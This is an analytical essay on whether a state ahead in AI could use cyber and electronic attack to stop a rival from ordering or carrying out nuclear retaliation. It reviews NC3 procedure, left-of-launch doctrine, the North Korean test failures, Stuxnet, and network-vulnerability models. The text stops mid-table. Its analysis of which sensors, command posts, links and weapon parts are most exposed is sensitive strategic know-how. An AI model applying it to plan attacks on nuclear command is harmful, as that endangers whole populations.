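# Cyber and electronic attack on nuclear command, control and communications by an AI-leading power

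## How an order to retaliate reaches the weapons

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, command posts and links through which a state detects an attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to its nuclear forces. A nuclear-armed state deters attack only while its rivals believe that its NC3 would still work after the first warheads had landed. Its missiles may survive in their silos and its submarines may be safe at sea, but they are useless if nobody can order their use. An AI-leading power is a state whose AI systems are well ahead of its rivals' and available for military use. The first question is whether such a power could use cyber and electronic attack to stop a nuclear-armed state that is behind it in AI (the laggard) from giving or carrying out an order to use its nuclear weapons. The second is what the laggard would do if it feared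 such an attack.

Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, define nuclear deterrence as preventing attack by ensuring that any aggressor would face unacceptable consequences in retaliation. The threat has to hold even if the enemy shoots first. Retaliation by a state that has already absorbed a nuclear attack is called a second strike, and governments pay for hardened silos, mobile launchers and submarines largely so that enough weapons survive to deliver one. Counterforce is attack on an opponent's nuclear forces or their command, meant to limit the opponent's ability to strike. An attacker who targets the weapons must find and destroy nearly all of them, since one surviving submarine can devastate a country. Attacking the command can make this unnecessary, provided that it stops every order from reaching the weapons.

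Most public knowledge of NC3 concerns the United States, which here would more likely be the attacker than the target. The US system is a patchwork that grew over seven decades, and its size is uncertain. The May 2025 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites an estimate of 204 separate ground, air and space systems, while the January 2026 edition cites one of 250. The difference comes from where one draws the boundary of NC3, not from new construction. According to Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 of these systems. They fall into four groups: sensors, command posts, the communications between them, and the forces themselves.

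### From warning to decision

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that the US Congress required, divides any American decision to use nuclear weapons into three phases: assessing the situation, developing and weighing courses of action, and directing the force. A large surprise attack is the hardest test of all three because the missiles' flight time limits the time available. According to the Congressional Research Service, a land-based missile from Russia reaches the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the American coast might take half that. Blair (2007) gives a range of 12 to 30 minutes.

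Infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rocket engines almost as soon as the missiles lift off. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), the fullest recent account of the sequence, ground stations process the satellite data and pass them immediately to the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado, which handles warning; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. About ten minutes after launch the missiles come within range of radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, which track them and estimate where they will land.

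The radars matter because American practice calls for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, before officers give an attack assessment their highest confidence. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026) recounts that the Defense Department issued this guidance after a training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980 each produced a false warning of Soviet attack. A president who waits for the radars uses up a third of the flight time before the discussion is properly under way, and the procedure does not stop a president from acting on the satellites alone.

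Meanwhile, duty officers give their commanders a first judgement of how likely the attack is to be real. More senior people join the telephone conference, and eventually the president does too. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that this process moves up the ranks in stages, though in a massive surprise attack the officer in charge at the Pentagon would probably bring in the president at once. A military aide who is always close to the president carries a briefcase with communications equipment and a book of strike options that planners prepared in advance. The president may pick one, ask for something else if time allows, or wait.

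To give an order, the president reads out a code from a card. This code, popularly called "the nuclear codes", proves only that the speaker is the president. The command centre then sends the crews a message containing the codes that unlock the weapons. An order therefore depends on two links, one from the president to a command centre and one from the command centre to the forces, and losing either is enough to stop it.

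Of the 30 minutes, radar confirmation takes up about the first ten, transmitting the order about one and firing silo missiles about two. That leaves at most 17 minutes to judge the data, find the president, connect the call, explain the options and get an answer. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts put the president's own share at under ten minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, puts it at two or three minutes at best. Nobody has timed the process in a real attack, and the estimates presumably differ because analysts make different guesses about how long the assessment takes. Radar confirmation would come sooner for a missile from a nearby submarine, but the whole sequence would have to fit into half the time.

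All these figures apply to a president who wants to launch the silo missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them. No rule requires a president to try. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that current policy also allows a president to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever weapons survive.

### From decision to launch

Once the Pentagon command centre has confirmed the president's identity, its staff turn the decision into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted order reportedly only about 150 characters long. It contains the chosen strike plan, the time of launch, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons, and is sent over several channels at once. The crews take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the message. If they match, the crews treat the order as genuine, and they have no other way to check it. An officer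 in an underground launch centre does not know why the order came or whether an attack is in progress.

The next step depends on the weapon. Silo missiles are the quickest to launch. Five two-officer crews oversee each squadron of 50 missiles, and a crew in effect votes to launch when its officers turn their keys together at the set time. Two crews are enough, so the missiles would still launch if the other six officers refused. Knight-Boyle puts the delay between order and launch at as little as two minutes. Because the silos are fixed, cables can reach them, with radio and airborne command posts as backups, but an enemy also knows exactly where they are. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

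Bombers are slow, but they can leave their bases early in a crisis, receive orders in the air by radio or satellite, and turn back if the order changes. Russia and China, unlike the United States, have mobile launchers for long-range missiles. A launcher in its garrison can use landlines. Driving off to hide makes it safer but worsens its connection, because it then depends on radio and satellite links, and its crew must be able to receive an order without giving away their position.

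Submarines are harder to reach because seawater blocks most radio. Very low frequency radio penetrates far enough for a submerged boat to receive it, and the US Navy transmits on these frequencies from shore and from aircraft that trail long wire antennas. These signals carry data slowly, but the order is only 150 characters long. Four people on board, including the captain, must reportedly take part in a launch. The missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order arrives according to Knight-Boyle, or 12 according to Lewis, in *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time*.

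The extra minutes hardly matter for submarines, because an enemy that cannot find a submarine cannot destroy it in the first half hour, or even the first day. The president therefore loses little by holding back its missiles until the situation is clearer. Chambers and colleagues argue that the more survivable the weapons are, the less urgent the decision becomes. But they add that in a large-scale attack the president might lose the connection to the force and be unable to respond effectively, and that this risk creates time pressure too. If a leader expects to lose contact with a submarine in 20 minutes, its ability to hide for two months is no reason to wait. Cyber and electronic attack on NC3 matters so much because it threatens the forces that are hardest to reach by physical attack.

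### Russia, China and Britain

Other nuclear-armed states have to carry out the same steps, but they have built different systems to do so. When 50 specialists met at Stanford in 2019 to compare these systems, they found technical differences and no common standard of performance. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019) also caution in *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* that most researchers study these systems from outside, and that secrecy limits what they can claim. This matters here because the state lagging in AI would be one of the less documented ones.

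Russia's system most closely resembles that of the United States. Blair described both countries' command and warning systems as geared to firing large numbers of missiles before the other side's warheads arrive. He called this going to war by checklist because so much of the procedure is set in advance. Russia also keeps many of its long-range missiles on road-mobile launchers, which makes radio links more important to it. China officially promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so on paper its system exists to deliver a second strike. Hayes and colleagues describe that system as much simpler than the American one, with modern technology being added and far less old equipment to work around. A small modern network has fewer neglected parts for an intruder to exploit, but it may also have fewer alternatives when a part fails. Britain relies on submarines alone, so it has no silos to lose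 and no reason to launch quickly. Each submarine captain has a sealed letter from the prime minister in case contact with London is permanently lost.

### The always/never problem

Cortino and Murphy set out the "always/never" requirement that American planners work under. The forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, in any conditions, which is called positive control. No weapon may ever launch or detonate without that order or by accident, which is called negative control. The need for negative control makes NC3 harder to design. If certain retaliation were the only aim, a government could give many people the means to launch and tell them to use their judgement, but no government wants that.

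Much of the procedure above is meant to ensure that nuclear weapons are never used without a legitimate order. Two people must act together at each critical step, and no single person knows enough to complete it alone. Most American weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent arming until someone enters the right code. Each of these measures can also stop a legitimate order from being carried out. If the code does not arrive, for example, the weapon stays locked. A state can reduce this risk by handing out codes or authority in advance, but it then depends more on the judgement and discipline of people far from the capital.

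An attacker can defeat "always" by blocking a genuine order, or defeat "never" by forging an order or a warning that prompts a real one. Stricter authentication makes forgery harder, but it also makes crews reject more genuine messages that arrive damaged or incomplete, as they do under jamming. A laggard that expects an attacker to block its orders therefore has a motive to relax the checks that protect everyone from a mistaken launch.

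### Cyber attack and electronic attack

A cyber attack uses software or network access to deny, delay or falsify what a computer system does. An electronic attack uses radio or other electromagnetic energy to jam or deceive sensors and communications. Both can block or falsify information without destroying anything.

Cyber and electronic attack differ mostly in what the attacker needs beforehand and in how long the effect lasts. Cyber attack requires a path into the target's computers, whether through a network, a supplier or a person. Finding one may take years, but the attacker can do that work in peacetime and leave the result in place, and the victim may notice nothing until the attacker uses it. Electronic attack requires a transmitter strong enough and close enough to affect the receiver. It usually works only while the transmitter is on, and operators who lose a signal to jamming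 tend to know at once that something is wrong. A buried cable to a silo cannot be jammed, although the computers at each end may be open to intrusion. An old analogue radio can be jammed but not hacked. Knight-Boyle notes that older American equipment was largely immune to cyber attack because it had no connection to the internet, and that modernisation is eroding this protection. Hays places much of the new risk where old systems meet digital ones.

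Cyber and electronic attack overlap because nearly every modern receiver has a computer behind it. A false signal that the software accepts as real data is an electronic attack with a cyber effect. The overlap is clearest in satellites, because operators control them by radio and their computers act on whatever commands they accept. The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion can also burn out circuits across a wide area, but planners generally treat it as an effect of nuclear weapons rather than as cyber or electronic attack.

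Officers on duty may struggle to tell why a communications link has failed. Nuclear explosions disturb the atmosphere enough to black out radio for a time, so a command post that loses a satellite link in a crisis could be facing jamming, a cyber intrusion, an ordinary fault or the first minutes of a nuclear attack. In the worst case, its staff have less than half an hour to work out which.

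## Disrupting missiles before launch: doctrine and known cases

"Left of launch" is the Pentagon's term for action taken before a missile is launched to stop or spoil the attack. Planners picture an attack as a timeline running from left to right, with interceptors operating to the right of the launch. Actions to the left include bombing a launcher, planting a faulty part in a missile factory, jamming the radio that carries the order to fire, and breaking into the computers that process it. Some officials also use the term for action in the first seconds of flight.

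Militaries have physically attacked missiles before launch since missiles were first used. CSIS, a Washington research institute, notes that Allied forces destroyed German V-1 flying bombs on their launchers in the Second World War, and that Iraq's Scud missiles were hard to find on the ground in the 1991 Gulf War. Cyber and electronic attack appeal to planners partly because they might work on a launcher that nobody can find.

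### Why interceptors are a bad bargain

A nuclear missile aimed at a city can miss by several hundred metres and still destroy it. An interceptor has to hit a warhead travelling at several kilometres a second, so it needs finer guidance and a network of radars and satellites. Defenders also need to fire more than one interceptor at each warhead, because single shots often miss. A New York Times investigation of March 2017, which the Anchorage Daily News (2017) reprinted as *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program*, found that the interceptors in Alaska and California had failed in 56 per cent of their flight tests, even under near-perfect conditions.

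If that rate held in war and each shot were independent, the defender would have to fire four interceptors at each warhead for a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. The United States built 44 of these interceptors, according to Kari Bingen in CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026). That is enough for eleven warheads, with about a one in three chance of stopping all eleven. An enemy could then offset four more interceptors by building one more missile. Even if each interceptor hit four times in five, the defender would have to fire two at each warhead for a better than 95 per cent chance of stopping it. Archer Macy, a retired admiral who once ran the Pentagon's joint missile-defence organisation, said in 2015 that "we cannot afford to build enough interceptors", as quoted in Mic's *North Korea's failed missile launches may have been a US effort*.

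On 5 November 2014 Admiral Jonathan Greenert and General Raymond Odierno, the chiefs of the US Navy and Army, sent Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel a memo that called the missile-defence strategy "unsustainable". Regional commanders had asked for about 44 missile-defence ships a year from 2012 to 2014 and wanted 77 for 2016, according to a member of Congress cited in USNI News' *Navy Officials Current BMD Strategy Unsustainable Greenert Asked Hagel for Review* (2015). Greenert and Odierno objected that the Pentagon kept buying equipment and stationing it abroad instead of looking for ways to deter attacks. Reuters' *Pentagon plans hard look at missile* (Lincoln Daily News, 2015) reported that they wanted a broader approach that included left-of-launch methods such as cyber attack.

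Hagel replied that the existing policy was sound and recommended only updating a 2011 study. The doctrine predated the memo. General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had publicly listed cyberwarfare, directed energy and electronic attack as additions to missile defence in 2013, and President Obama had ordered more such attacks on North Korea's missile programme in early 2014. Greenert and Odierno added the budget argument, and others have continued to make it. Admiral William Gortney, who commanded the defence of North America, told Congress in 2015 that the services wanted "kinetic and non-kinetic options to keep missiles on the rails", and to shoot down only what was left.

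### What each method is supposed to achieve

Sabotage of missile parts begins years before any crisis, when agents slip defective components into the supply chain. The missile fails when the component does. President George W. Bush accelerated a programme of this kind against North Korea, and the United States used the same technique for years against Iran. The technique works better against a country that buys parts abroad, as North Korea does, than against one that makes its own. The attacker cannot choose when a part will fail, and the owner may find the defect in a test. Sabotage also leaves the command system intact, so the government can still order a launch and have the order obeyed. In a crisis, neither side would know how many missiles would fly.

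Jamming takes effect when it is used, and can keep a launch crew from receiving orders or a headquarters from receiving radar and satellite data, though the same links may also serve conventional forces. It is difficult to get a transmitter within range of launchers deep inside a large country. Melissa Dalton, a former Pentagon official for homeland defence, told the CSIS panel that left-of-launch options depend on bases and overflight rights from allies.

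Cyber attacks on command links are meant to block an order, delay it, or corrupt it so that the crew rejects it. Some officials hoped to do more, and according to The Washington Times (2025), research at the time of the Greenert-Odierno memo included ways to disable launch controls or send commands that would make a missile explode on its launcher. Both are much harder, because an intruder in the network that carries orders may not have access to the equipment that fires the missile.

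Officials intended to use these weapons once they had detected preparations for a launch. That plan suits liquid-fuelled missiles that a crew must drive out and fuel, but not solid-fuelled missiles in silos, which give few signs before they fire. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, told The Washington Times that launches from China's new silo fields, built for more than 350 intercontinental missiles, would be harder to foresee for this reason, while mobile missiles leaving their garrisons are easier to track. An attacker targeting the silos would have to act on a guess that a launch was coming, or have the disruption already in place.

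### Golden Dome

In January 2025, Donald Trump made pre-launch attack a formal part of national missile defence. In his executive order founding the programme now called Golden Dome, he called for a system that can "defeat missile attacks prior to launch and in the boost phase", which is the first minutes of flight, while the engines burn. Officials have said little about how they would stop missiles before launch. When asked about "left of launch", the military term for action before a missile is fired, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said "Can't talk about it". Officials usually respond this way because a rival who learns of a weakness can repair it. General Stephen Whiting of US Space Command said in September 2025 that he wanted to push engagements earlier, "and eventually left of launch", suggesting that he did not think the United States could yet do it reliably. Special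 operations forces are also working on the problem, according to their deputy commander, Lieutenant General Sean Farrell, so cyber attack is one of several means.

Statements from 2026 confirm the ambition but give little new detail about the means. Reporting on a Senate hearing in April, The Washington Times (2026) listed cyberattacks beside interceptors and lasers among the tools of Golden Dome. Officials expected the programme to cost $185 billion and its first elements to be in service by mid-2028. In his *Posture Statement*, General Joshua Rudd (2026), the head of US Cyber Command, called his command "a key contributor" to the programme. The passage concerns strengthening American defences, so the contribution could consist largely of protecting Golden Dome's own networks. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute expects left of launch to play some part but says outsiders do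 not know how large. He also warns that electronic disruption can lose its effect in combat as the enemy adapts.

The adversaries that American missile defence is meant to counter have changed more clearly than the technology. Older defences were meant for a handful of North Korean missiles, but officials now justify Golden Dome by citing the arsenals of China and Russia. Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for space policy, told the senators that "strategic stability cannot be based on U.S. societal vulnerability to assured retaliation". He presented the programme as a complement to American nuclear weapons and said that Beijing and Moscow object to it because they want to keep their power to coerce. Chinese and Russian planners could reasonably take his statement about retaliation to mean that the United States no longer accepts their ability to retaliate after a nuclear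 attack, and would interpret "prior to launch" with that in mind.

In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of spending three years trying to break into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which supplies time signals to China's satellite navigation system. Missile forces use such signals for targeting and control. The NSA had no comment. Defence analysts told The Washington Times that the episode was a significant clue to the left-of-launch programme, but they were guessing at the motive. Neither government has produced evidence that an intruder at the centre could have disturbed any missile, nuclear or conventional.

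### Canopy Wing

The United States was planning attacks on the Soviet command system by the 1980s, if not earlier. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) describes Canopy Wing as a programme that combined electronic warfare with information operations to weaken Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. In a war, the United States would have tried to disrupt communications between Soviet commanders and their missile units, and to mislead both.

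James Hall, a US Army signals analyst, served at the American listening station in West Berlin from 1982 to 1985. Between 1983 and 1988 he sold secrets, including the Canopy Wing plans, to East Germany and the Soviet Union, using a middleman to carry documents and money. A military court sentenced him to 40 years in prison in 1989.

Warsaw Pact officials who learned of the programme through this espionage said that it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". Their reaction is good evidence that the plans existed and that Warsaw Pact professionals took them seriously, but poor evidence that the plans would have worked. Intelligence officers have reason to exaggerate the importance of their best finds, and the methods were never tried in a war. Hall's treachery also exposed a weakness in any such programme, because many people have to know about it and any one of them can tell the target where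 to look. If the United States had gone to war in 1988 relying on Canopy Wing, its enemy would already have had years to study the methods.

### The North Korean missile tests

North Korea is the only nuclear-armed state whose missiles the United States has reportedly attacked by cyber and electronic means. The Times investigation, based on public records and interviews with Obama and Trump administration officials, found that Obama ordered the Pentagon in early 2014 to step up its attacks on the North's missile programme, hoping to wreck test launches in their opening seconds. After discussions with the government, the newspaper withheld details that might have helped North Korea defend itself. The reporting is strong evidence that the campaign existed, but it is much less certain that the campaign brought down any missiles.

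The argument that it did rests mainly on the Musudan, a missile that can be carried by truck and has the range to reach the American base on Guam. North Korea tested it eight times in 2016 and succeeded once, which is the source of the well-known 88 per cent failure rate. A follow-up by the Times in April 2017, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea's missile program shaken*, compares this with the usual failure rate of 5 to 10 per cent for test flights of rockets in development. *The US has been conducting a secret cyberwar against North Korea's nukes*, from Business Insider, cites a failure rate of 13 per cent for Russian launches of the same type of missile. The timing also looked suspicious, because North Korea had made dependable missiles since the 1980s and began to fail badly after Obama's order, whereas countries normally get better at building rockets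 with practice.

These comparisons are weaker evidence of sabotage than they seem. If the Musudan had a natural failure rate of 13 per cent, the chance of seven or more failures in eight launches would be about four in a million, and sabotage would be an obvious possible explanation. But 13 per cent is the rate for a mature missile launched by the country that designed it. If an untested copy with local changes fails 70 per cent of the time, the chance rises to about one in four. The inference depends on the assumed failure rate, and nobody knows the right one. The launches were also not independent, because a design fault that destroys one missile will probably destroy the next.

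North Korea's own test schedule makes the higher rate plausible. A CNN commentary carried by Gant News noted that the North had apparently never flown the Musudan in the ten years after it first appeared, then launched it four times in two months, and every launch failed. Engineers who try again within weeks have little chance to find out what went wrong.

Jeffrey Lewis (2017), a specialist on North Korea's missiles, rejected the sabotage theory outright in *Is the United States Really Blowing Up North Korea's Missiles?* He argued that the launches failed because the country was developing many new missiles at once, with both liquid and solid fuel, and failures are normal for new missiles. Several of the solid-fuelled ones were working well, which is hard to reconcile with a campaign against the whole programme, though it would fit one that concentrated on the most dangerous missile. Lewis's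 explanation also accounts for the suspicious timing, since the dependable missiles of earlier decades were variants of proven Soviet designs and the Musudan was far more advanced. John Schilling, an engineer who studies the same programme, said in April 2017 that he had seen no specific evidence of cyber attack. He thought North Korea's imported parts would be an easier target.

According to the April follow-up, even Cyber Command and the National Security Agency found it nearly impossible to tell whether sabotage had caused any given North Korean missile failure, because the wreckage was at the bottom of the sea and bad welding can look much like a successful attack. The journalist Bob Woodward later reported that the attacks targeted command, control, telemetry and guidance systems before and during test launches, with a "mixed" success rate. O'Donnell reasonably concludes in *U.S. anti-missile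 cyber defense could be less effective than claimed* that if results were mixed against North Korea's simpler missiles, American plans to blind a Chinese missile force deserve some doubt.

On this evidence, the campaign may well have spoiled some launches, but ordinary engineering faults could explain most or all of the failures. It probably had more effect by spreading distrust than by spoiling launches. Kim Jong Un reportedly ordered an inquiry into American sabotage and a hunt for spies. William Perry, a former defence secretary, thought disrupting tests was a good way to delay the development of a long-range missile. Any delay was short, as North Korea successfully tested its first intercontinental missile in July 2017, four months after the Times published its investigation.

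A test is also a far easier target than a wartime launch. If an attack on a test fails, the attacker loses little and can try again at the next one. In a war the North would fire from many sites, using mobile launchers that it moves around to confuse its enemies, and a single missile that the attacker failed to stop could destroy a city.

### What Stuxnet required

The United States and Israel used a malicious program, Stuxnet, to damage centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet did not target missiles, but it remains the best-known case of software breaking machinery in a guarded nuclear facility, and it gives some idea of the effort involved. The plant's control computers were not connected to the internet, so the attackers had to find another way to get the program inside, and they had to know exactly which equipment the Iranians had installed and how it behaved.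 Lindsay argues that almost every new target of a cyber operation requires custom engineering and a great deal of intelligence, sometimes from human agents, whereas an army can test a standard weapon on a range and then rely on it anywhere.

Even so, Natanz was a relatively easy target, as the Times noted in its North Korean investigation. The plant stayed in one place, and the attackers could return to it repeatedly. Stuxnet worked for several years, until the Iranians understood what was happening and recovered. Its makers could be patient because it did not matter exactly when a centrifuge broke.

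An attack on a launch order has to work within minutes, on a day the attacker may not choose, and perhaps years after the attacker first gained access. In the meantime the owner may have replaced a computer or updated its software, and the attacker might not notice that it had lost access. The attacker would have to prepare separately for each type of missile and each command network. It could not rehearse on the real system, because a visible failure would alert the owner.

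### No case from a crisis

Nobody is known to have stopped a nuclear-armed state from launching in a crisis. The closest reported attempt concerned Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems* (2019) reports that the United States carried out cyber attacks on Iranian weapons systems in 2019, after Trump called off an air strike, to keep Iran from firing missiles at American forces in the region. Iran did not fire, but it may never have intended to. It is even harder to judge whether such attacks could stop a nuclear launch, because no government has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945 and there has been no real order to block.

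Even on the generous assumption that American sabotage caused every Musudan failure and would work just as well in war, it would probably not stop a salvo of these North Korean missiles. If North Korea fired eight, and each independently had the same 88 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one would fly is about two in three. With twenty missiles, it rises to 93 per cent. A failure rate that would cripple a test programme is therefore far too low to disarm a country, unless a single fault can stop many missiles at once.

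## What must fail before a state cannot retaliate

A fault can stop many missiles at once only if it lies in something they all depend on. That could be the sensors that detect an attack, the hubs that process their data, the command posts, the links that carry orders, or a part inside the weapons. An attacker can try to stop any of these from working (denial), make it work too late (delay), or leave it running with false data that mislead the people who rely on it.

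A state loses its ability to retaliate only if its leaders cannot decide, its orders cannot arrive or its weapons will not work. Many weaknesses would cause none of these failures. *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018), a Chatham House study, lists 13 areas that a cyber attack might reach, from communications between command centres to the weather data that planners use for targeting. Bad weather data might make a warhead miss a hardened silo, but a warhead aimed at a city would still destroy it.

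### Sensors and processing hubs

Lindsay distinguishes blinding a warning system, so that it misses a real attack, from spoofing it, so that it reports an imaginary one. A laggard with blinded sensors would lose the chance to launch its silo missiles before incoming warheads destroyed them. Delaying the warning by ten minutes would do nearly as much harm, since even the United States would have at most 17 minutes to decide. But neither would prevent the laggard from retaliating with its surviving weapons, because the explosions would reveal the attack and submarines can carry out a launch order without radar data.

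Spoofing could also create a false alarm as convincing as the one in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming missiles after detecting sunlight reflected off clouds. However, a state planning to strike first does not want its target to believe that missiles are on the way. In *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018) considered a third party or a non-state group the most plausible source of a forged alarm, and expected a state to disrupt warning systems to hide a real attack. The most useful false data for an AI-leading power would therefore show no attack under way.

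Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that warning networks are harder to blind than they used to be. For most of the nuclear age, warning depended on a few satellites that did little else. A rich state now combines data from many kinds of sensor, and an attacker would need a separate way into each kind and a separate flaw to exploit there. Software can also compare the sensors and discard a reading that disagrees with the rest. Schneider makes exceptions for a sensor that is the only source of some kind of warning and for a large batch of sensors from one supplier. A laggard with only a handful of warning satellites has gained little from this change.

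A few large processing centres combine the data from all these sensors. An attacker might cut off a centre's electricity or cooling, but backup generators and manual procedures would probably restore it before long, so this would help only if it coincided with a strike. False data are a more serious threat at a centre than at a sensor, because a false reading from one sensor is only one input among many, whereas a change made inside the centre alters the combined picture that commanders see.

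### Command posts and links

Nuclear states deliberately keep few command posts, because each additional person who can order a launch might do so without permission. Schneider describes these posts as the most fragile part of the network. They have few connections and pass orders in one direction, so losing them can disable everything below them. She also considers them the hardest targets for a cyber attack, since an intruder would need access to cables on the defender's soil or to encrypted radio and satellite signals.

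An attack that blocks a command post stops orders from going out unless another post can take over. Delay matters most for weapons that are about to be destroyed. False data could lead commanders to believe that their forces had already launched or that the war had ended. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer thought a forged launch order, the possibility that most frightens the public, was less credible than the other scenarios they examined, but they expected the risk to grow.

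Schneider divides the links into three kinds. Radio relays can be jammed or intercepted, but the attacker has to be within range, and many relays are mobile. Satellite links are easier to attack electronically because their ground stations often stay in one place. Cables are the most secure because an attacker must physically reach them. They are safest on home territory and more exposed under the sea, but a commander who cannot get to one end of a cable cannot use it.

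False data on any of these links may have the same effect as blocking it, because a crew will reject a genuine order that arrives with corrupted codes. If the attack also cuts the hotline between the rival governments, neither side can explain what it is doing or ask the other to stop.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer cite civilian cases as evidence that attacks on communications are possible. During the 2015 cyber attack on Ukraine's electricity grid, a flood of traffic blocked the power company's customer telephone lines. In 2003 the Slammer worm, a self-spreading program, shut down a safety display at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio for five hours. These cases show that an attacker can overload a network without understanding it in detail, but they are weak evidence about nuclear forces, which use dedicated links and keep several in reserve.

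### The weapons themselves

An attacker who cannot block a launch order might still be able to sabotage the weapon. A faulty component could prevent or delay a launch, and false navigation data could send the missile to the wrong place. A mixed force is harder to disable because a flaw in a submarine's navigation would not affect a bomber. A force that relies on one type of missile, or uses the same chip in several, is easier to disable. Schneider thinks hidden access to many weapons at once would tempt a state to strike first more than any attack on a single launcher would, but gaining that access would mean infiltrating the supply chain, which takes many years of preparation.

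Hidden hardware can go unnoticed for a long time. Starting in the late 1970s, Soviet intelligence modified 16 electric typewriters in the American embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad to transmit every keystroke. According to the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), the United States found out only because a friendly intelligence service tipped it off. A device that must stay silent for years and then disable a missile on command is harder to build and test than one that only collects information, but the missile's owner would be no more likely to notice it before it was triggered.

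Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer add that an attacker may not need to plant anything, because a false but credible claim to have done so could also undermine the owner's confidence. Such a bluff might win concessions in a crisis, but it would not make a first strike safer, because the weapons would still work and the attacker would know it.

### How the shape of the network matters

Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, argues that the structure of a network determines how far the damage from a cyber attack spreads. Most other writing on cyber attack focuses on what a given flaw would let an intruder do. Her argument draws on percolation theory, which studies how networks fall apart as they lose nodes (such as sensors and command posts) or the links between them. A network with a few large hubs and few paths works normally until it loses a hub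 and then fails suddenly, while one with many small nodes and many paths degrades slowly because information can go around the gaps.

Suppose that one command post has a single line to each of ten launch sites. Disabling one launch site removes a tenth of the force, but disabling the command post cuts off all of it. If the state instead has three command posts, each with a line to every site, losing any one post cuts off no sites. The state must then guard three times as many lines, and someone could send an unauthorised order from any of three places. Schneider thinks states must trade resilience against control, efficiency and cost. In an interview for the Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, she suggested that, as a compromise, states that trust only a few people with the decision could keep few command posts but connect them by more paths of different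 types.

Her framework is a four-cell table that combines this distinction with entanglement, the use of the same or neighbouring systems for both conventional and nuclear missions.

| | Large, sparse nodes with few paths | Small, dense nodes with many paths |
|---|---|---|
| **Entangled with conventional systems** | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
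| **Separate from conventional systems** | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient to cyber attack, but least efficient and most expensive |

Deliberate use is most likely where the nuclear network is separate and depends on a few hubs, because the attacker knows which network it is hitting and can be fairly confident that the attack will be decisive. If the same hubs also serve conventional forces, an enemy may attack them in an ordinary war, and the owner may mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. The result could be inadvertent escalation, meaning nuclear use that conventional operations were not intended to provoke. Where many small nodes serve both missions, no single node is worth much to an attacker, but the system is so complicated that its operators may misread a failure and cause an accident. A separate network of many small nodes avoids most of these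 problems, but few governments would want to pay for it.

The table sets out hypotheses, which nobody can test against cases because no cyber attack has led to nuclear use. The internet, Schneider's example of a resilient network, can lose a very large number of nodes at random and still function, but an attacker would choose targets deliberately. A network in which most nodes have few connections and a few have exceptionally many could survive decades of accidents and then collapse when someone attacked those few. A laggard should therefore count the paths that would remain after an intelligent enemy had removed the best ones.

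Schneider concludes that cyber attacks that falsify data are the most dangerous kind, worse than attacks on weapons platforms or central command posts. She thinks they are more likely to succeed, because a large and varied network is hard to destroy but it is easy to make people doubt it. As a young officer in South Korea, she watched a screen for signs of a North Korean attack. A more experienced colleague could tell her which sensors malfunctioned at which time of day, so she could ignore one suspicious track and still trust the rest. With the far greater number of sensors today, she says, she would have to believe everything or nothing. If nuclear forces are already on alert and junior officers have authority to use them, that loss of trust could lead to an accidental launch.

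Her own war games give some reason for doubt. Players who were unsure what a cyber attack had done to them usually became cautious and slowed down, and in the interview she said that, on the evidence, deliberate escalation was the most likely route to war. False data may still be the most dangerous form of attack for the world, but it is of limited use to a state that wants to disarm its rival. That state needs the rival's forces not to fire, and confused officers may still launch their nuclear weapons.

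### Independent routes and shared flaws

A simple calculation, with illustrative numbers that do not describe any country, shows how much redundancy helps. Suppose that a laggard has *n* independent routes for an order to retaliate, that any one of them is enough, and that the attacker can block each with probability *p*. The chance that all of them are blocked is *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.9, the attacker stops the order 66 per cent of the time against four routes and 43 per cent of the time against eight.

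Real routes are seldom fully independent. Two radio systems may use the same chip, or a satellite terminal and a cable exchange may run the same software. When supposedly separate systems fail at once because they share a component, design or supplier, engineers call it a common-mode failure. Suppose a shared flaw blocks every route with probability *c*, and the attacker must otherwise block each of *n* routes independently, with probability *p* of success on each. The attacker's total chance of success is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ. With *c* at 0.5, *p* at 0.9 and eight routes, this is about 72 per cent.

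| Routes | Order blocked, no shared flaw | Order blocked, *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 83% |
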